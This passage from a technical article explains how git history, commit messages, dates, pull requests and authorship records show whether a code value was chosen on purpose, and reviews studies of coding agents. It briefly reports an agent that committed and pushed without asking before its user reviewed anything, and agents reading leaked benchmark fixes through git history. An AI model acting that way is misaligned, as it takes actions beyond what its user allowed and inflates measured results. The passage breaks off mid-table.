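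Downloading the full history doesn't help if the earlier commits were never in this repository. A project that moved from another version control system may begin with one huge import commit, and a squash merge replaces all the commits of a branch with one. In both cases, blame correctly identifies a commit that contains hundreds of unrelated decisions.

### Searching for text that has changed or disappeared

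Blame only covers lines that still exist, so it can't show that a comment once explained item A, or that someone removed a test of the value. The `git log` command has three options that search the history.

`-S` lists the commits that changed how many times a piece of text occurs in a file. `-G` lists the commits whose diff adds or removes a line that matches a pattern. `-L` follows a range of lines, or a function, back through the history and prints each change to it. The differences matter for item A:

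| Command | Commits it lists |
|---|---|
| `git log -S'UPLOAD_TIMEOUT = 37'` | The formatting commit only |
| `git log -S'UPLOAD_TIMEOUT=37'` | The commit that set 37, and the formatting commit |
| `git log -G'UPLOAD_TIMEOUT *='` | All three commits |
| `git log -L12,12:upload.py` | All three, and possibly others that changed nearby lines |

The first command fails because the text with spaces did not exist until the formatter ran. Searching for the bare name with `-S` would miss the change from 30 to 37, since the name occurs equally often before and after. The pattern in the third command allows any number of spaces and leaves out the value, so it catches both kinds of change.

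Both text searches require knowing what to look for, so if the constant was renamed, a search for the new name goes back only as far as the renaming. By default, both searches also miss edits made while resolving a merge conflict, because `git log` doesn't compare merge commits with their parents.

If the agent doesn't know the wording of a deleted line, it can use `git blame --reverse` to search forwards through the file's history. `git blame --reverse b52e90c4 -- upload.py` starts from the commit in which someone set the value to 37 and shows the last commit in which each line of that version still existed. If that version had an explanatory comment, the output would include the comment and the last commit that contained it.

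`git log -L` needs no search text, but its list can include commits that changed only neighbouring lines. This happens because, when a commit rewrites a line together with its neighbours, git follows the whole group through earlier history.

Islam and Uddin (2025), in *HistoryFinder*, compared the accuracy of `git log -L` on Java methods with that of tools that parse the code and follow a method by name. Their own tool, HistoryFinder, first looks in the parent commit for a method with the same name and parameters. If there is none, it looks for a method in the same file whose text is at least 70% similar, then for one in another changed file that is at least 75% similar. CodeShovel, an earlier tool, also matches methods by similarity.

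The test covered 400 methods from 40 projects. Precision is the share of listed commits that really changed the method, and recall is the share of real changes that the tool listed. The ranges span three groups of methods:

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| `git log -L` with a line range | 49–68% | 69–77% |
| `git log -L` with a function name | 41–60% | 58–69% |
| CodeShovel | 93–97% | 84–99% |
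| HistoryFinder | 96–100% | 98–99% |

HistoryFinder's developers also made the answer key. They combined the output of five other tools, checked every commit by hand and added missing ones. They had tuned their thresholds on 100 of the 400 methods. The small gaps between the research tools therefore deserve some caution, but this can't explain why git's own command is so far behind. Such a key is hard to write. Islam and Uddin corrected the histories of 40 of the 200 methods in CodeShovel's original key, not counting changes to formatting, annotations and documentation comments.

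Item A is a constant in a Python file, outside any function, so neither research tool would help with it. For code inside a Java method, the results suggest using `git log -L` to find candidate changes and then checking each diff. The list may omit about a quarter of the real changes.

### How well blame finds the origin of a bug

Most measurements of blame come from research on bugs. The SZZ algorithm looks for the commit that introduced a bug. It takes the commit that fixed the bug, finds the lines that the fix changed or deleted, and runs blame on them in the version just before the fix. The commits that blame returns are suspected of introducing the bug.

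To test this, researchers need to know which commit was at fault. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) relied on what developers themselves had said, searching 19.6 million commits for messages such as "fixes a bug introduced by" followed by a commit identifier. After checking the results by hand, they kept 1,930 fixes and tested SZZ on the 1,115 in eight common languages.

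The simplest version, which uses plain blame, found 69% of the commits that introduced bugs (its recall), but only 39% of the commits it named had introduced one (its precision). A variant that ignores changes to comments, blank lines and formatting raised precision to 45% but lowered recall to 60%. The best balance came from a variant that also discards merges and similar commits, then keeps only the most recent candidate. It reached 66% precision and 57% recall. Its F1 score, an average of the two that is weighted toward the lower value, was 0.61, compared with 0.50 for plain blame.

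Every variant failed on 311 of the fixes, and Rosa and colleagues read through them to find out why. In some, the faulty line was next to the one that the fix changed. In others, the fix only added lines, which have no earlier history to trace. Reverts also caused failures. In one project, blame led to a commit that only undid an earlier change, and a second blame step from there found the right one. The test may leave out harder cases, because it relies on fixes whose developers had evidently found the commit that introduced the bug and named it in a message.

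Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSZZ*, gave the job to a language model, GPT-5-mini, with five tools that wrap `git blame`, `git show`, `git grep` and the searches described above. The instructions tell the model to start with blame and then classify each commit that it finds. If the commit only reorganised code or merged branches, the model should blame again from the parent. If it introduced new logic, the model should ask whether the bug would exist without that commit. The researchers removed any text that gave away the answer, and tested the system on about 2,100 bug fixes. The F1 scores were:

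| Data set | SZZ with plain blame | AgentSZZ |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 0.507 | 0.748 |
| GitHub projects in C | 0.466 | 0.815 |
| GitHub projects in Java | 0.401 | 0.735 |
| Apache projects | 0.318 | 0.556 |

In one Linux case, blame pointed to a commit that had replaced indirect function calls with direct ones. The model classified this as reorganisation, searched the repository for the function involved, and looked up its name before the change. That led to a commit in a different file that had rewritten the event handling four years before the fix. No `git blame` option would have found that commit, because the faulty line and the repaired line were never the same text.

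Only part of the gain came from judging when to look past a commit. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the detailed instructions with minimal ones, recall fell on all four data sets, but the F1 score on Linux only fell from 0.748 to 0.711. Without the tools, it fell to 0.157. They also tried a general coding agent that used the same model and wrote its own git commands. It scored below 0.3 on every data set, although they reported inconsistent figures for it and ran it only once. I wouldn't generalize this result to current coding agents, most of which use stronger models.

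In 24 of 50 sampled wrong answers, the model named a nearby plausible commit without going back to the earliest relevant one, and in another 11 it stopped at a later related commit. It had reported high confidence in 40 of the 50. The paper doesn't give the rate of high confidence among correct answers, so the model's confidence ratings may have some value, but they would not have alerted a user to most of these mistakes.

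### What carries over from bugs to intent

None of these studies examined whether the person who wrote a line meant it to be there. Their figures are still relevant to item A, but some are too pessimistic and others omit the hard part.

Plain blame's 39% precision measures how often the commits it flags introduced the bug, not how often it correctly identifies the last commit to change a line. A fix may touch ten lines with ten different histories when only one of them contained the mistake. Blame can then be right about the last change to all ten and still produce nine false suspects. An agent that asks about item A already knows which line it cares about, and it avoids most of the cases in which the fix only added lines or the fault was in another file. But blame still tends to stop too early, at a formatting commit or some other plausible stopping point. Stopping early accounted for 35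 of the 50 errors in Lyu and colleagues' sample.

A revert can be some of the best available evidence of intent, but an agent that borrows its search rules from bug research would discard it, because reverts are noise when looking for bugs. Suppose someone had changed 37 to 30 and a colleague had changed it back a week later. SZZ would do well to skip the second commit, but an agent judging item A should read it first, because it shows that somebody saw the round number in use and restored the odd one. Repeated adjustments to a value are also evidence of intent, because each one means that someone looked at the number.

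Git blame returns a commit for every committed line, whether or not anyone meant to put it there, so getting a commit back has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of whether the line was deliberate. The ratio is also close to 1 when blame returns a formatting commit, because formatters rewrite deliberate and incidental lines alike.

The trace of item A ends at `b52e90c4`, which changed the value from 30 to 37. The number therefore came from neither the formatter nor the original version of the file. But a developer who tried 37 while debugging and then ran `git commit -a` would have left the same change to the line as one who meant to keep it. The agent has to read the rest of the commit to tell which happened.

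## Reading the commit: message, scope, dates and linked discussion

The rest of commit `b52e90c4` may show whether someone chose the 37 on purpose. This command prints most of what the agent needs:

```
$ git show --stat --date=short \
    --format='author date: %ad%ncommitter date: %cd%n%n%B' b52e90c4
author date: 2024-03-12
committer date: 2024-03-14

Raise upload timeout, gateway drops at 40 s

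 requirements.txt | 2 +-
 upload.py        | 2 +-
 2 files changed, 2 insertions(+), 2 deletions(-)
```

The `--stat` option lists the changed files instead of the diff. Without it, `git show b52e90c4` shows that the commit upgrades the HTTP library in `requirements.txt`, the list of libraries the program needs.

### What the message establishes about one line

The commit message for item A describes the change and gives a reason from outside the code. The gateway, a server that passes traffic between the program and its destination, cuts connections after 40 seconds. With a timeout of 37 seconds, the program stops waiting three seconds earlier and can report the failure itself. People are unlikely to write such a message about a number left over from debugging, so the message's likelihood ratio is well above 1.

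The message doesn't explain why the developer chose 37 over 35 or 38, or why 30 was too short, though presumably some uploads took longer. An agent asked to tidy the module still knows enough to leave 37 alone. Rounding down to 30 would undo the commit, and rounding up to 40 would remove the margin. The message doesn't rule out 35, but some upload may take 36 seconds.

Before relying on a message, the agent should compare it with the diff. Here both raise an upload timeout. They can disagree when a developer changes a commit's contents with `git commit --amend --no-edit`, which keeps the old message. Different messages on the same diff would have been worth very different amounts:

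| Message | What it would suggest about the 37 |
|---|---|
| "Raise upload timeout, gateway drops at 40 s" | Deliberate, with a reason that someone can check |
| "Raise upload timeout" | Deliberate, but with no way to tell whether the reason still applies |
| "Address review comments" | Probably deliberate; the reason may be in the pull request |
| "Update HTTP library" | Possibly an accidental inclusion |
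| "wip" | Almost nothing |

Codoban and colleagues counted developers who complained of uninformative commit messages, so their survey doesn't show how many commits lack a stated reason.

Coding agents can make this worse by summarising the diff. "Change UPLOAD_TIMEOUT from 30 to 37" is accurate and adds nothing that the diff doesn't already show. Stetsenko wants agents to record what they know at the time of the commit in named trailers. In that format, item A's commit might have read as follows (the rejected value and the untested case are invented):

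```
Raise upload timeout, gateway drops at 40 s

Constraint: Gateway closes connections after 40 s
Rejected: 45 s | gateway cuts the upload first
Directive: Keep this below the gateway's limit
Not-tested: Uploads over the office VPN
```

The `Constraint` line gives a later reader something to check, and the `Rejected` line would stop an agent from trying 45 again. Stetsenko also proposes a command to list constraints that may be out of date. The weakness is that an agent filling in the fields afterwards, with only the diff to go on, can invent an alternative that nobody considered, and the trailer will look the same as a genuine one. Stetsenko concedes that people may approve poor entries without reading them, and claims only that a fixed format makes trust easier to audit.

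### Whether the rest of the commit serves the same purpose

The message for item A doesn't mention the HTTP library. The library update might still belong with the timeout change, for instance if the new version fixed a bug in how the library counts seconds. The agent can check the library's release notes for such a fix, and check whether `upload.py` uses anything only the new version provides. In the example it finds no connection, so the commit is tangled.

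This barely weakens the evidence about item A, because the message names the timeout. But someone checking whether the library version was deliberate would find a detailed message about a different file. A good message on a tangled commit may explain only some of the changes, so an agent should check whether it covers the particular line.

The number of files a commit changes is a poor guide to whether it is tangled. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, illustrate this with a patch that adjusts the logging level, replaces the entry `local` with `sqlite` in a dictionary of backends, and changes the default backend from `local` to `sqlite`. The two backend changes have to stay together, because with only one of them the program looks up a name missing from the dictionary and fails to load.

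If undoing one change breaks another, they probably belong together. Changes that work independently can also belong together if they share a purpose, as a feature and its documentation do.

*AtomicCommitBench* gives some idea of how often separate pieces of work touch the same file. It contains 800 runs of consecutive commits from 10 Python projects. Each run has a single author and at most 48 hours between commits. In 35.4% of the runs, at least one file had edits that the author had put into different commits. If each author had made only one commit, at the end of the run, over a third of those commits would have mixed separate pieces of work within a single file. Splitting the changes by file wouldn't recover the original commits either, because 59.5% of them touched at least two files. These figures don't measure how often developers commit tangled work, and the projects are mature,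 with fairly tidy histories.

Agents' changes may be harder to read if nobody splits them into smaller commits. Jiang and colleagues studied 131 patches that Claude Opus 4.6 produced over whole development runs. The median patch changed seven files in 21 separate places and added 350 lines. Their tool, RucTangle, uses an agent to group the changes by purpose and order the groups. It then applies them one at a time and checks that the project's tests still load after each step. If they don't, it reorders or regroups the changes, and merges neighbouring commits as a last resort.

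RucTangle split the patches into a median of eight commits, and the tests loaded after every one. Only 63% to 79% of the histories produced by four other methods passed the same check. The check matters to later readers because `git bisect`, which searches for the commit that broke a test, has to run the code at intermediate commits.

### What squash merges, rebases and imports erase

Suppose the developer had worked on a branch, first setting the timeout to 45, then lowering it to 37 when the gateway cut off an upload, then updating the library. A squash merge would add the combined changes to the main branch as one commit. The main branch's history would no longer show the 45, which was the best evidence that someone had tested the value.

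The old messages may survive a squash, because `git merge --squash` prepares a draft message that includes them. But the developer can delete the draft, and even a complete list doesn't show which lines each message described. If the branch went through a pull request on GitHub, the separate commits are usually still available. For pull request 88, `git fetch origin pull/88/head` downloads them, and the agent can then run `git blame` on that version.

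Where the original commits are gone, an agent can only guess at the grouping. *AtomicCommitBench* measured how well agents do this by giving them the combined diff and the code from before it, without any git history. The score is the Adjusted Rand Index, which is 1 when the agent's grouping matches the developer's exactly and about 0 when the match is no better than chance:

| Model and agent program | Score |
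|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.46 |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 0.43 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code | 0.31 |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 0.29 |

Newer models may do better. The scores somewhat understate the agents' ability, because a developer's grouping is only one of several reasonable ones. A common error was grouping all changes in the same file. Hints about which changes depended on each other raised the two lowest scores by 0.05 to 0.08. Even an agent with a perfect score would recover only which changes belonged together, and would still have to guess why they were made.

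A rebase copies commits onto a new parent. Each copy keeps its message, author and author date but gets a new identifier and committer date. A fresh clone may not contain the old commit, even if an issue or a later message cites its identifier. The developer may also never have tried the change with the code it now follows, so "tested with the slow gateway" in a message may refer to an earlier state of the program.

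An interactive rebase, `git rebase -i`, also lets a developer reorder, combine, reword or drop commits, so a tidy series can be a later reconstruction of messy work. This doesn't necessarily weaken a provenance check, because whoever cleaned up the branch had another chance to notice a stray debug edit.

Bulk imports omit the most history, because the original commits are in another repository. When a project's history was converted from Subversion, an older version control system, using `git svn`, each commit message normally has a `git-svn-id` line that points to the old revision.

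Many projects copy in a library's source code, and the commit that adds it often names the version in its message. The agent can compare the file with that release to see where an odd line came from. If the release contains the line, it came from the library's developers, and the question is whether they intended it. If it doesn't, someone changed the file locally, and the agent should look for a reason before replacing it with a fresh copy.

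### Author date and committer date

Item A's commit has an author date of 12 March, which is normally when the developer made the original commit, and a committer date of 14 March, which is when someone created the present version.

| Operation | Author date | Committer date |
|---|---|---|
| `git commit` | Time of the command | Time of the command |
| `git commit --amend` | Unchanged | Time of the command |
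| `git rebase` or `git cherry-pick` | Unchanged | Time of the copy |
| `git am`, which applies an emailed patch | Date in the email | Time of the command |
| Squash merge | Time of the new commit | Time of the new commit |

Options can change most of these defaults. The author date is the better guide to when someone chose 37. The two-day gap probably means someone amended, rebased or reapplied the commit, which is weak evidence about intent.

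`git log` displays the author date by default, but its `--since` option filters by committer date. So `git log --since=2024-03-13` would list item A's commit with a displayed date one day before the cutoff. After a large rebase, hundreds of commits can have nearly the same committer date even though their author dates span months.

A commit's author date and committer date can both be wrong. They come from the clock of the computer that ran the Git command, and anyone can override them with the environment variables `GIT_AUTHOR_DATE` and `GIT_COMMITTER_DATE`. A date in 1970 usually means a clock or a conversion tool started counting from zero.

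A commit contains its parent's identifier, so it must have been created after the parent. If its committer date is earlier than the parent's, at least one of the two dates is wrong. An author date earlier than the parent's is normal after a rebase. To find out which of two commits on a branch came first, an agent should follow the parent links and ignore the dates. `git merge-base --is-ancestor` checks whether one commit is an ancestor of another.

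A commit's dates are most useful when compared with events outside the repository. If the gateway's operators had announced the 40-second limit on 11 March, the commit's author date would support its message, but if they had announced it in May, the message would need another explanation.

### The issue and the pull request

A commit message has room for a short reason, and the longer argument is often in an issue or a pull request. Git doesn't store these discussions, so an agent needs access to the hosting service to read them. Many messages include a number such as `#88`. (In a project that has changed hosts, the number may now belong to an unrelated issue.)

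Item A's message has no number. The agent can still search for a pull request with GitHub's command-line tool, using `gh pr list --state merged --search b52e90c4`, or look for the merge that brought the commit into the main branch:

```
git log --merges --ancestry-path b52e90c4..HEAD
```

The last entry in that list is the oldest merge after the commit, and its message often gives the pull request's number. In the example, both searches find nothing, so someone probably pushed the commit straight to the main branch. There is no sign that anyone reviewed the value.

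A review comment about the line itself would have been excellent evidence. If a reviewer had asked "why 37?" and accepted the answer, two people would have considered the number. Approval of the whole pull request is much weaker evidence, because reviewers can miss individual lines and often miss their effects.

Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, measured how well the text of a pull request can separate intended effects from unintended ones. His tool, Testora, works in three steps:

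1. A language model reads the pull request and writes small test programs that use the changed code.
2. Testora runs each program on the code from before and after the change and keeps those whose output differs.
3. The model reads the title, description, commit messages and discussion, and judges whether the developer intended the difference.

In the third step, the model answers five questions. One is whether the new output matches the developer's intent. The others screen out trivial or random differences, as well as test programs that misuse the library.

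Pradel ran Testora on hundreds of pull requests to four popular Python libraries. The tool found 19 bugs that developers had merged without noticing, and 11 changes that had fixed a bug by accident. One pull request to the scientific library scipy added support for a new kind of array to an entropy function. It also changed the function's result for the same ordinary input from 2.3588 to 2.5285, though nothing in the pull request suggested that the mathematics should change.

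To measure Testora's accuracy, Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand, 139 as intended and 25 as unintended. With GPT-4o-mini, 58% of the differences Testora flagged as unintended were unintended (precision), and it flagged 60% of all the unintended ones (recall). Using GPT-4o instead raised precision to 69% but lowered recall to 40%. When GPT-4o-mini answered only one question about intent, precision fell to 24% and recall rose to 91%.

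These percentages translate roughly into likelihood ratios for intent. Testora flagged about 26 differences. The 15 correct flags covered 60% of the unintended differences, and the 11 wrong ones covered about 8% of the intended differences, so a flag has a ratio of about 0.13. No flag has a ratio of about 2.3, which is modest evidence of intent. Both figures are uncertain because there were only 25 unintended cases, and all the models Pradel tested are now old.

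Testora also checks whether a change's effects were intended, which is slightly different from whether the code was put there on purpose. The developer who changed the entropy function presumably meant to write every line of the new code but didn't intend one of its effects. In item A, a developer could have chosen 37 on purpose without knowing that another part of the program also reads the constant.

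### Later reverts and repeats

The agent should also find out what happened to the change after the commit. `git revert` creates a new commit that undoes an earlier one, and by default its message contains the earlier commit's full identifier. `git cherry-pick -x` likewise adds the identifier when someone copies a commit to another branch. One search finds both:

```
git log --all --grep=b52e90c4
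```

The `--all` option includes other branches. The search misses commits that changed the value back by hand, so the agent should also repeat the earlier search for changes to the line, `git log --all -G'UPLOAD_TIMEOUT *='`. If someone had copied the commit to a release branch, that would be further evidence of intent, because people seldom choose a change for a release without a reason.

A revert needs more care when the original commit is tangled. Suppose the library update had crashed the program and a colleague had reverted `b52e90c4` in a hurry. The timeout would have gone back to 30 along with the library, though nobody had decided to change it. An agent that found 30 in the file and a revert in the history might conclude that someone had rejected 37. The revert's message, or a later commit that restores only one half of the change, would help show whether the colleague meant to undo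 the timeout change.

In the example, the searches find no revert of the change, no copy of it elsewhere, and no later commit that touched the line except the formatter's. So the case that item A is deliberate rests almost entirely on one sentence in a commit message. That sentence is specific and matches the diff, so the agent should leave the 37 alone. It could also add a comment that repeats the reason, so the next reader doesn't have to search for it.

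### Whether history helps coding agents

Reading a commit's message, scope, dates and linked discussion takes time, so it matters whether doing so improves an agent's work. The available experiments concern bug repair, where history is one of several sources of help.

In *HAFixAgent*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a repair agent information from the commit that `git blame` returned for the faulty lines. They tested it on 854 Java and 501 Python bugs, and in the main experiment also told it exactly which lines were at fault. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the strongest of three models, the agent repaired 4.4% more Java bugs and 1.1% more Python bugs when the history was presented in the best way than it did without history. Weaker models gained more, up to 64.3%.

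Shi and colleagues also report a much larger gain when they count a bug as repaired if any of three kinds of history led to a fix. By that count, the agent repaired 684 of the Java bugs, against 522 without history. But this compares three attempts with one, so some of the extra repairs may have come from the extra attempts. Blame was no use for 28.9% of the Java bugs and 12.6% of the Python bugs, because their fixes only added lines.

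Jiang and colleagues tested whether a well-organised history helps. They collected 453 patches in which a coding agent had broken tests that used to pass, and asked other agents to repair the damage. Some of the repairing agents saw only the broken code. Others also received the patch split into separate commits with messages. Pass@1 is the share of attempts that fixed all the broken tests without breaking others:

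| History given to the agent | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 30.8% |
| Commits from Armchr | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| Commits from Atomizer | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Commits from RucTangle, with a bisect result | 31.3% | 36.0% |

In the last row, RucTangle had already run `git bisect` and told the agent which commit had probably caused the failure. The other two tools supplied only commits and messages, so their gains of 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points are probably closer to what the history alone contributed. Jiang and colleagues didn't test RucTangle's commits without the bisect result.

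Four more models tried 150 of the patches once each, with and without RucTangle. The repair rate rose from 29.3% to 36.0% for MiMo-V2.6-Flash and from 50.0% to 53.3% for Qwen3.7-Flash. It stayed at 61.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and fell from 50.0% to 48.7%, a difference of two repairs, for GPT-6-Luna. With the history, all six models fixed the original failures more often, but five also broke other tests more often.

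Individual runs show how a commit message can help or mislead. In one task, an agent had added a call that marked part of an XML document as processed but also cleared its contents before the program had read them. Without the git history, Qwen3-Coder-Next removed the call, which fixed the failing test but broke three others. In a run with the history, it read in the commit message why the call was there and moved it after the code that reads the contents. This is close to the judgement item A requires, because the model had to work out what an odd line was for before changing it.

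In another task, the faulty commit had deleted line breaks from a program's help text. Its message called them "redundant" because "callers already handle line breaks", which was false. Qwen3-Coder-Next found the deletion and proposed restoring the line breaks several times, but it kept returning to the message and raised the possibility that the tests were wrong. It used up its 80 steps without changing anything. In a second attempt it raised similar doubts but made the repair, and all the tests passed.

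A language model had written that message afterwards, while splitting the patch. The stated reason was its interpretation of the diff, but looked like a record of the original author's thinking. An agent can guard against this by treating a message as a claim to test. In the help-text case, checking one of the callers would have settled the question. For item A, the agent can check the gateway's configuration to see whether it drops connections at 40 seconds.

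Another problem with experiments on history is that the history may contain the answer. Benchmarks often take a real bug from an open-source project, set the code back to just before the fix, and ask an agent to repair it. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public version of one such benchmark, SWE-Bench-Pro, still had the later commits in its repositories, so an agent could display the real fix with `git show`.

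When Gupta and colleagues removed the later commits, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% of tasks solved to 50.6%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each lost between three and four points, while most of the other models hardly changed. They also ran four Qwen models with instructions that made git commands compulsory. Before editing a file, the agent had to run `git log -p` and `git blame` on it, and it had to search the whole history for every symbol named in the task. The table shows the share of tasks solved:

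| Model | Normal instructions | Compulsory git commands | Later commits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 64.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.4% | 66.8% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.4% | 55.5% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 46.7% | 48.9% | 45.2% |

In the middle column, Gupta and colleagues attribute 23.1 points of Qwen3.6 27B's 66.8% to leaked fixes, which is more than its lead over the last column. The same is true of the other three models, so the middle column is weak support for making agents read the history. Gupta and colleagues report no run that combined compulsory git commands with a cleaned history, which leaves the benefit of reading the legitimate history unknown.

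In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found the same leak in a benchmark covering several programming languages. They ran eight models on 300 tasks before and after removing the later commits. No model scored higher after the removal, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, though each figure comes from a single run. Some task descriptions also included a pull request number, which an agent could use to find the fix.

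Looking up later commits is part of a proper provenance check in a working repository, though it spoils the measurement in a benchmark. For example, if a colleague's unmerged branch changes `UPLOAD_TIMEOUT` from 37 to 55 because the gateway's limit has gone up, the agent should find that branch before it writes a comment justifying 37.

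## Using authorship: people, bots and coding agents

Knowing who made a commit can help in two ways. Some people are more likely than others to have chosen a value such as 37 with care, and a named person can answer a question. For item A, git gives this answer:

```
$ git show -s --format='author:    %an <%ae>%ncommitter: %cn <%ce>' b52e90c4
author:    Jo Larkin <jo@example.com>
committer: Jo Larkin <jo@example.com>
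```

Neither line proves that Larkin typed the number. Git normally copies both from the `user.name` and `user.email` settings on the computer where someone runs the command, without checking them.

### Which identities anyone can set

| Record | Who can set it |
|---|---|
| Author name and email | Anyone who makes a commit |
| Committer name and email | Anyone who makes a commit |
| `Co-authored-by` trailer, which credits a further author | Anyone who writes the message |
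| Account that opened a pull request | Someone with access to that account |
| Signature | Someone with access to the private key |

GitHub uses the email address to link a commit to a profile, so a commit with a developer's address appears under that developer's profile, whoever made it. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) describes how attackers exploit this. In 2021, for instance, someone pushed malicious commits to the PHP source code under the names of real developers.

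An agent tidying a module will more often find author information that is misleading by accident than information that was forged. Commits made on a shared server may all list `root` as the author, and one person may appear under two email addresses. Some projects list such aliases in a `.mailmap` file.

A signature is harder to fake than an author name. `git commit -S` signs a commit with a private key, and `git log --show-signature` checks the signature. But few developers sign their commits. Sharma and Kancherla examined 60 popular repositories over five years, leaving out bots and commits made on GitHub's website, and found valid signatures on about 10% of commits. The share was 28% in security projects and under 3% in machine learning projects.

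*Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits. That count includes commits signed with GitHub's own key, which GitHub applies to edits and merges users make on its website. Only 0.74% of authors had commits signed with a personal key. GitHub's "Verified" badge may therefore mean only that the commit was made through the website.

Even a personal signature is only evidence of who made a commit, not of whether they intended every change in it. If Larkin has set git to sign commits automatically, `git commit -a` can include a stray debug edit in a signed commit. An agent running on Larkin's machine may also be able to sign with the same key.

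### What a person's role adds

To see who usually works on a file, an agent can count commits by author:

```
$ git shortlog -sn HEAD -- upload.py
    23  Jo Larkin
     3  Tom Vance
```

(Without `HEAD`, the command may wait for input when a program runs it.) Larkin is evidently the main developer of this module. A maintainer who sets a timeout probably knows how the gateway behaves, so the value is more likely to be deliberate. But maintainers can often push without review, as Larkin seems to have done here, so nobody else had a chance to catch a value left in by mistake.

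A one-time contributor is more likely to include a setting that suits only their own machine, but a maintainer usually has to approve the contribution. None of the studies covered here measured how much a person's role changes the chance that a line is deliberate. Role is probably weak enough evidence that a specific commit message should outweigh it.

A bot's name can be more informative. The agent should look past a formatting bot's commit, as it did with `8c41d7e2`. A dependency bot proposes new library versions as they are released. If one had made the update in `requirements.txt`, the version number would reflect a release date rather than anyone's preference. The policy of staying up to date would still be deliberate, because somebody switched the bot on.

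A name is more dependably useful for giving the agent's user someone to ask. The developers whom Codoban and colleagues interviewed had the most success recovering deeper reasons by asking the author. If the author has left, a reviewer or the next most frequent contributor may know the answer.

### How coding agents appear in commits

Coding agents make the names on a commit harder to interpret. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists the marks that agents leave in commits, all of which users can turn off. Most often, an agent adds itself in a `Co-authored-by` trailer and leaves the developer as author. Less often, it appears as the author or committer. Some agents also add a line such as "Generated by: Claude".

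*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) notes that agents also write the trailer as `Co-Authored-By`, so a search should ignore case:

```
git log -i --grep='^co-authored-by:' -- upload.py
```

`git blame` shows only the author field, and `git log --author` searches only that field. An agent that relies on either command will see Larkin's name even if the commit has a trailer naming Claude.

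A missing trailer is weak evidence that a person wrote the code. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that Cursor, another coding agent, lets them turn its trailer off. Visual Studio Code's default for crediting GitHub's Copilot changed in three consecutive releases, so whether a commit has a Copilot trailer may depend on which version someone had installed.

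Commits can also omit an agent's authorship by accident. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project with 2,778 commits, of which 788 (28.4%) name an agent as author or co-author. The true number is higher, because early agent sessions used the host computer's git identity and added no trailer. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) found explicit signs of AI authorship in 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests that the widely used AIDev dataset labels as human.

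People's work is also sometimes labeled as an agent's. For *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) inspected 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, an agent and a person had both contributed in 21.8%, and a person had made all the substantive changes in 6.2%. The rest were unclear.

The person named as author may not have read the commit. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated work, includes a report from a user who asked an agent for a few small refactors. The agent made them, then committed and pushed without asking, before the user had reviewed anything.

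A project can reduce this uncertainty by also recording human work. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examines student repositories in which an `Agent:` trailer names the tool, and `Agent: none` declares that a person did the work. Under this convention, a commit with no trailer is undeclared, so a later reader has no reason to assume a person wrote it.

### Detecting an agent without a signature

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether agents' commits can be identified without their signatures. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories and labelled the work of five agents by account name or, for Claude Code, by its trailer. They then removed these signatures and trained detectors to distinguish agents' commits from people's commits of the same period. They tested the detectors on repositories that were not used in training.

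The best detector, which weighs the words in the commit message and the diff, reached an AUC of 0.859, meaning it scores a randomly chosen agent's commit above a randomly chosen person's about 86% of the time. But agents had made only 5.9% of the test commits, and at that share only about a third of the commits it flagged were agents' (precision 0.332). It found about half of the agents' commits (recall 0.497).

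In 1,000 commits with the same mix, agents would have made 59. The detector would flag about 29 of those, along with about 59 of the 941 commits by people. Of its 88 flags, a third would be right. The same figures give the likelihood ratio of a flag:

odds before the flag = 0.059 ÷ 0.941 ≈ 0.063

odds after the flag = 0.332 ÷ 0.668 ≈ 0.497

likelihood ratio = 0.497 ÷ 0.063 ≈ 8

A flag therefore raises the odds of agent authorship about eightfold, but it is still wrong two times in three because the starting chance is only 5.9%. Without a flag, the chance falls to about 3%. In a repository where agents make half the commits, a flag would be right 89% of the time, provided the detector worked equally well there.

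Some of the apparent errors may be correct. Horikawa and colleagues count any commit without a recognised signature as human, so the human group can contain undeclared work by agents.

Most of the evidence that an agent wrote a commit is in the commit message. In a typical repository, the median message from Claude Code had 73 words and the median message from a person had 10. A detector that read only the message reached an AUC of 0.859, while one that read only the diff reached 0.716. Among commits of similar size, the best detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600. It fell to 0.524, barely better than chance, when the detector had not been trained on Claude Code commits. A developer who asks an agent for short messages would presumably remove much of the evidence these detectors use.

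### Why other studies report higher scores

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports an F1 score of 97.2% for a classifier that identifies which of five known agents produced a pull request. The score doesn't measure how well the classifier distinguishes agents from people, because the data included no human work. Codex also raised the average, since it had produced 65% of the pull requests and was easy to recognise. The classifier identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests.

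AgenTag, Ghaleb's later system, does separate agents from people, with an F1 score of 0.89. It also classifies whole pull requests, which include a description and often several commit messages. Its test set contained equal numbers of pull requests from agents and people.

| Study | Task | Agents' share of the test set | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
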